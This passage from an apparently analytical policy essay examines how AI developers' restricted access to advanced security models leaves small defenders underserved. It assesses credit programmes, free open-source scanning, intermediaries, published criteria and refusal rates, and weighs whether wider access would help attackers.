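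Mosk's data do not yet show attackers moving elsewhere. The number of flaws that attackers exploited in the partners' products did not change. The share of newly disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, but much of that drop comes from the increase in disclosures. If disclosures more than double and the number exploited stays level, the share falls by more than half. It would also be hard to tell from a comparison with excluded firms whether attacks on partners had fallen or attacks on everyone else had risen.

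### What the remedies can do

| Remedy | Whom it mainly helps | Size or scope | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security grants | Those who cannot pay | $10 million in credits | Applicants need a proven record |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | Those who cannot pay | $35 million in credits | A few large grants first, all for open-source security |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Open-source projects that cannot pay | Free scans | Established projects with time to check reports |
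| Access through intermediaries | Those who cannot prove themselves | Customers of approved products | Fixed outputs only |
| Individual tier | Those who cannot prove themselves | Defense Access | Paid plan, photo identification |
| Published criteria and appeals | Those refused or not invited | Anthropic publishes its criteria | No independent appeal |

The credits are small compared with the need. A low reading of Anthropic's estimate is that 200,000 defenders will need the best tools. Divided among them, $35 million comes to $175 each, about the cost of one break-in test, and $10 million comes to $50. OpenAI's later $1 billion programme for defenders such as water utilities and community banks would come to $5,000 each. Credits help more defenders when recipients spend them on shared software, which is the purpose of the Anthropic fund.

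Credits have often gone to organisations that needed them least. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing. Companies as rich as Apple and Google could use them, although so could smaller groups that maintain critical software. Open-source organisations got $4 million in cash, which can pay a maintainer to write a patch, while credits mostly create more work for maintainers to review. OpenAI wanted its $10 million to go to teams that had already found and fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure, so an unproven team that cannot pay has to prove itself here as well.

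Free scanning removes the price barrier, and the reports are fairly reliable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, reports that professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of OSS Scanner and found 85 good enough to report. Another 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was wrong. However, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that the service is for projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and that brand-new projects do not typically qualify. This is reasonable, because a report doesn't help a project that has nobody to write the patch, but it means that overloaded volunteers get the least help. Anthropic has started a programme for operators of power, water and transport systems that includes on-site engineers. This directly addresses the shortage of staff, but would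 be hard to extend to thousands of small utilities.

Intermediaries spare a hospital most of the burden of proof, because Anthropic vets the company that makes the security tool and that company deals with the hospital. The hospital still has to pay for the tool. Claude Security can scan a customer's code with Mythos 5 at ordinary token prices, but at launch this option was available only to customers on Claude's Enterprise plan. Relying on intermediaries also strengthens the complaint about competition, since security companies with access can sell Mythos-based products and their rivals cannot.

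When criteria are published, applicants at least know what to prepare. People can reapply to Anthropic, but its instructions describe no appeal to anyone independent. A refused applicant could reasonably expect a written reason and a second reviewer. Detailed reasons might help a malicious applicant improve a forgery, but telling someone that a certificate is missing from a public directory reveals little.

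Developers should also publish refusal rates for each kind of applicant. Suppose 9,000 established firms and 1,000 newcomers apply, all of them honest, and the developer refuses 5% of the firms and 60% of the newcomers. The overall refusal rate is 10.5%, which looks tolerable even though the developer turns away most newcomers.

### When wider access would arm attackers

Anthropic defends its limits by arguing that wider access would also help attackers. In June it wrote that a general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. To release Fable 5 a week later, it blocked much of the security work that excluded defenders wanted to do. It has since argued that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful uses.

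In the example with ten systems, if all ten owners had the strong protection, ten attackers would manage one break-in between them instead of five. The defence therefore holds only if admitting the last two owners would bring in more than 40 extra attackers, or let the existing ones succeed against protected systems more than half the time. Admitting two hospitals is unlikely to add 40 attackers. But one stolen account, resold widely, could give many attackers the model, so the danger depends more on leaks than on the honesty of the people admitted.

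The defence therefore holds when applicants want a model with few safeguards, the developer cannot verify them or trust them to protect their accounts, and attackers have no free model that is nearly as good. It is weaker for the European banks, whose identity nobody doubted. Giving them access would still have added some risk, because every partner has contractors who might let an outsider in.

The defence does not justify high prices for customers who have already passed vetting, because a discount for them would not let in anyone the developer has not checked. It is also a poor reason to withhold finished patches for software a customer owns, because a patch is much harder to misuse than a model that writes exploits on request. Attackers can learn from a patch, as they do from every public security update, but a small hospital that never gets the patch is easier to attack than one that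 does.
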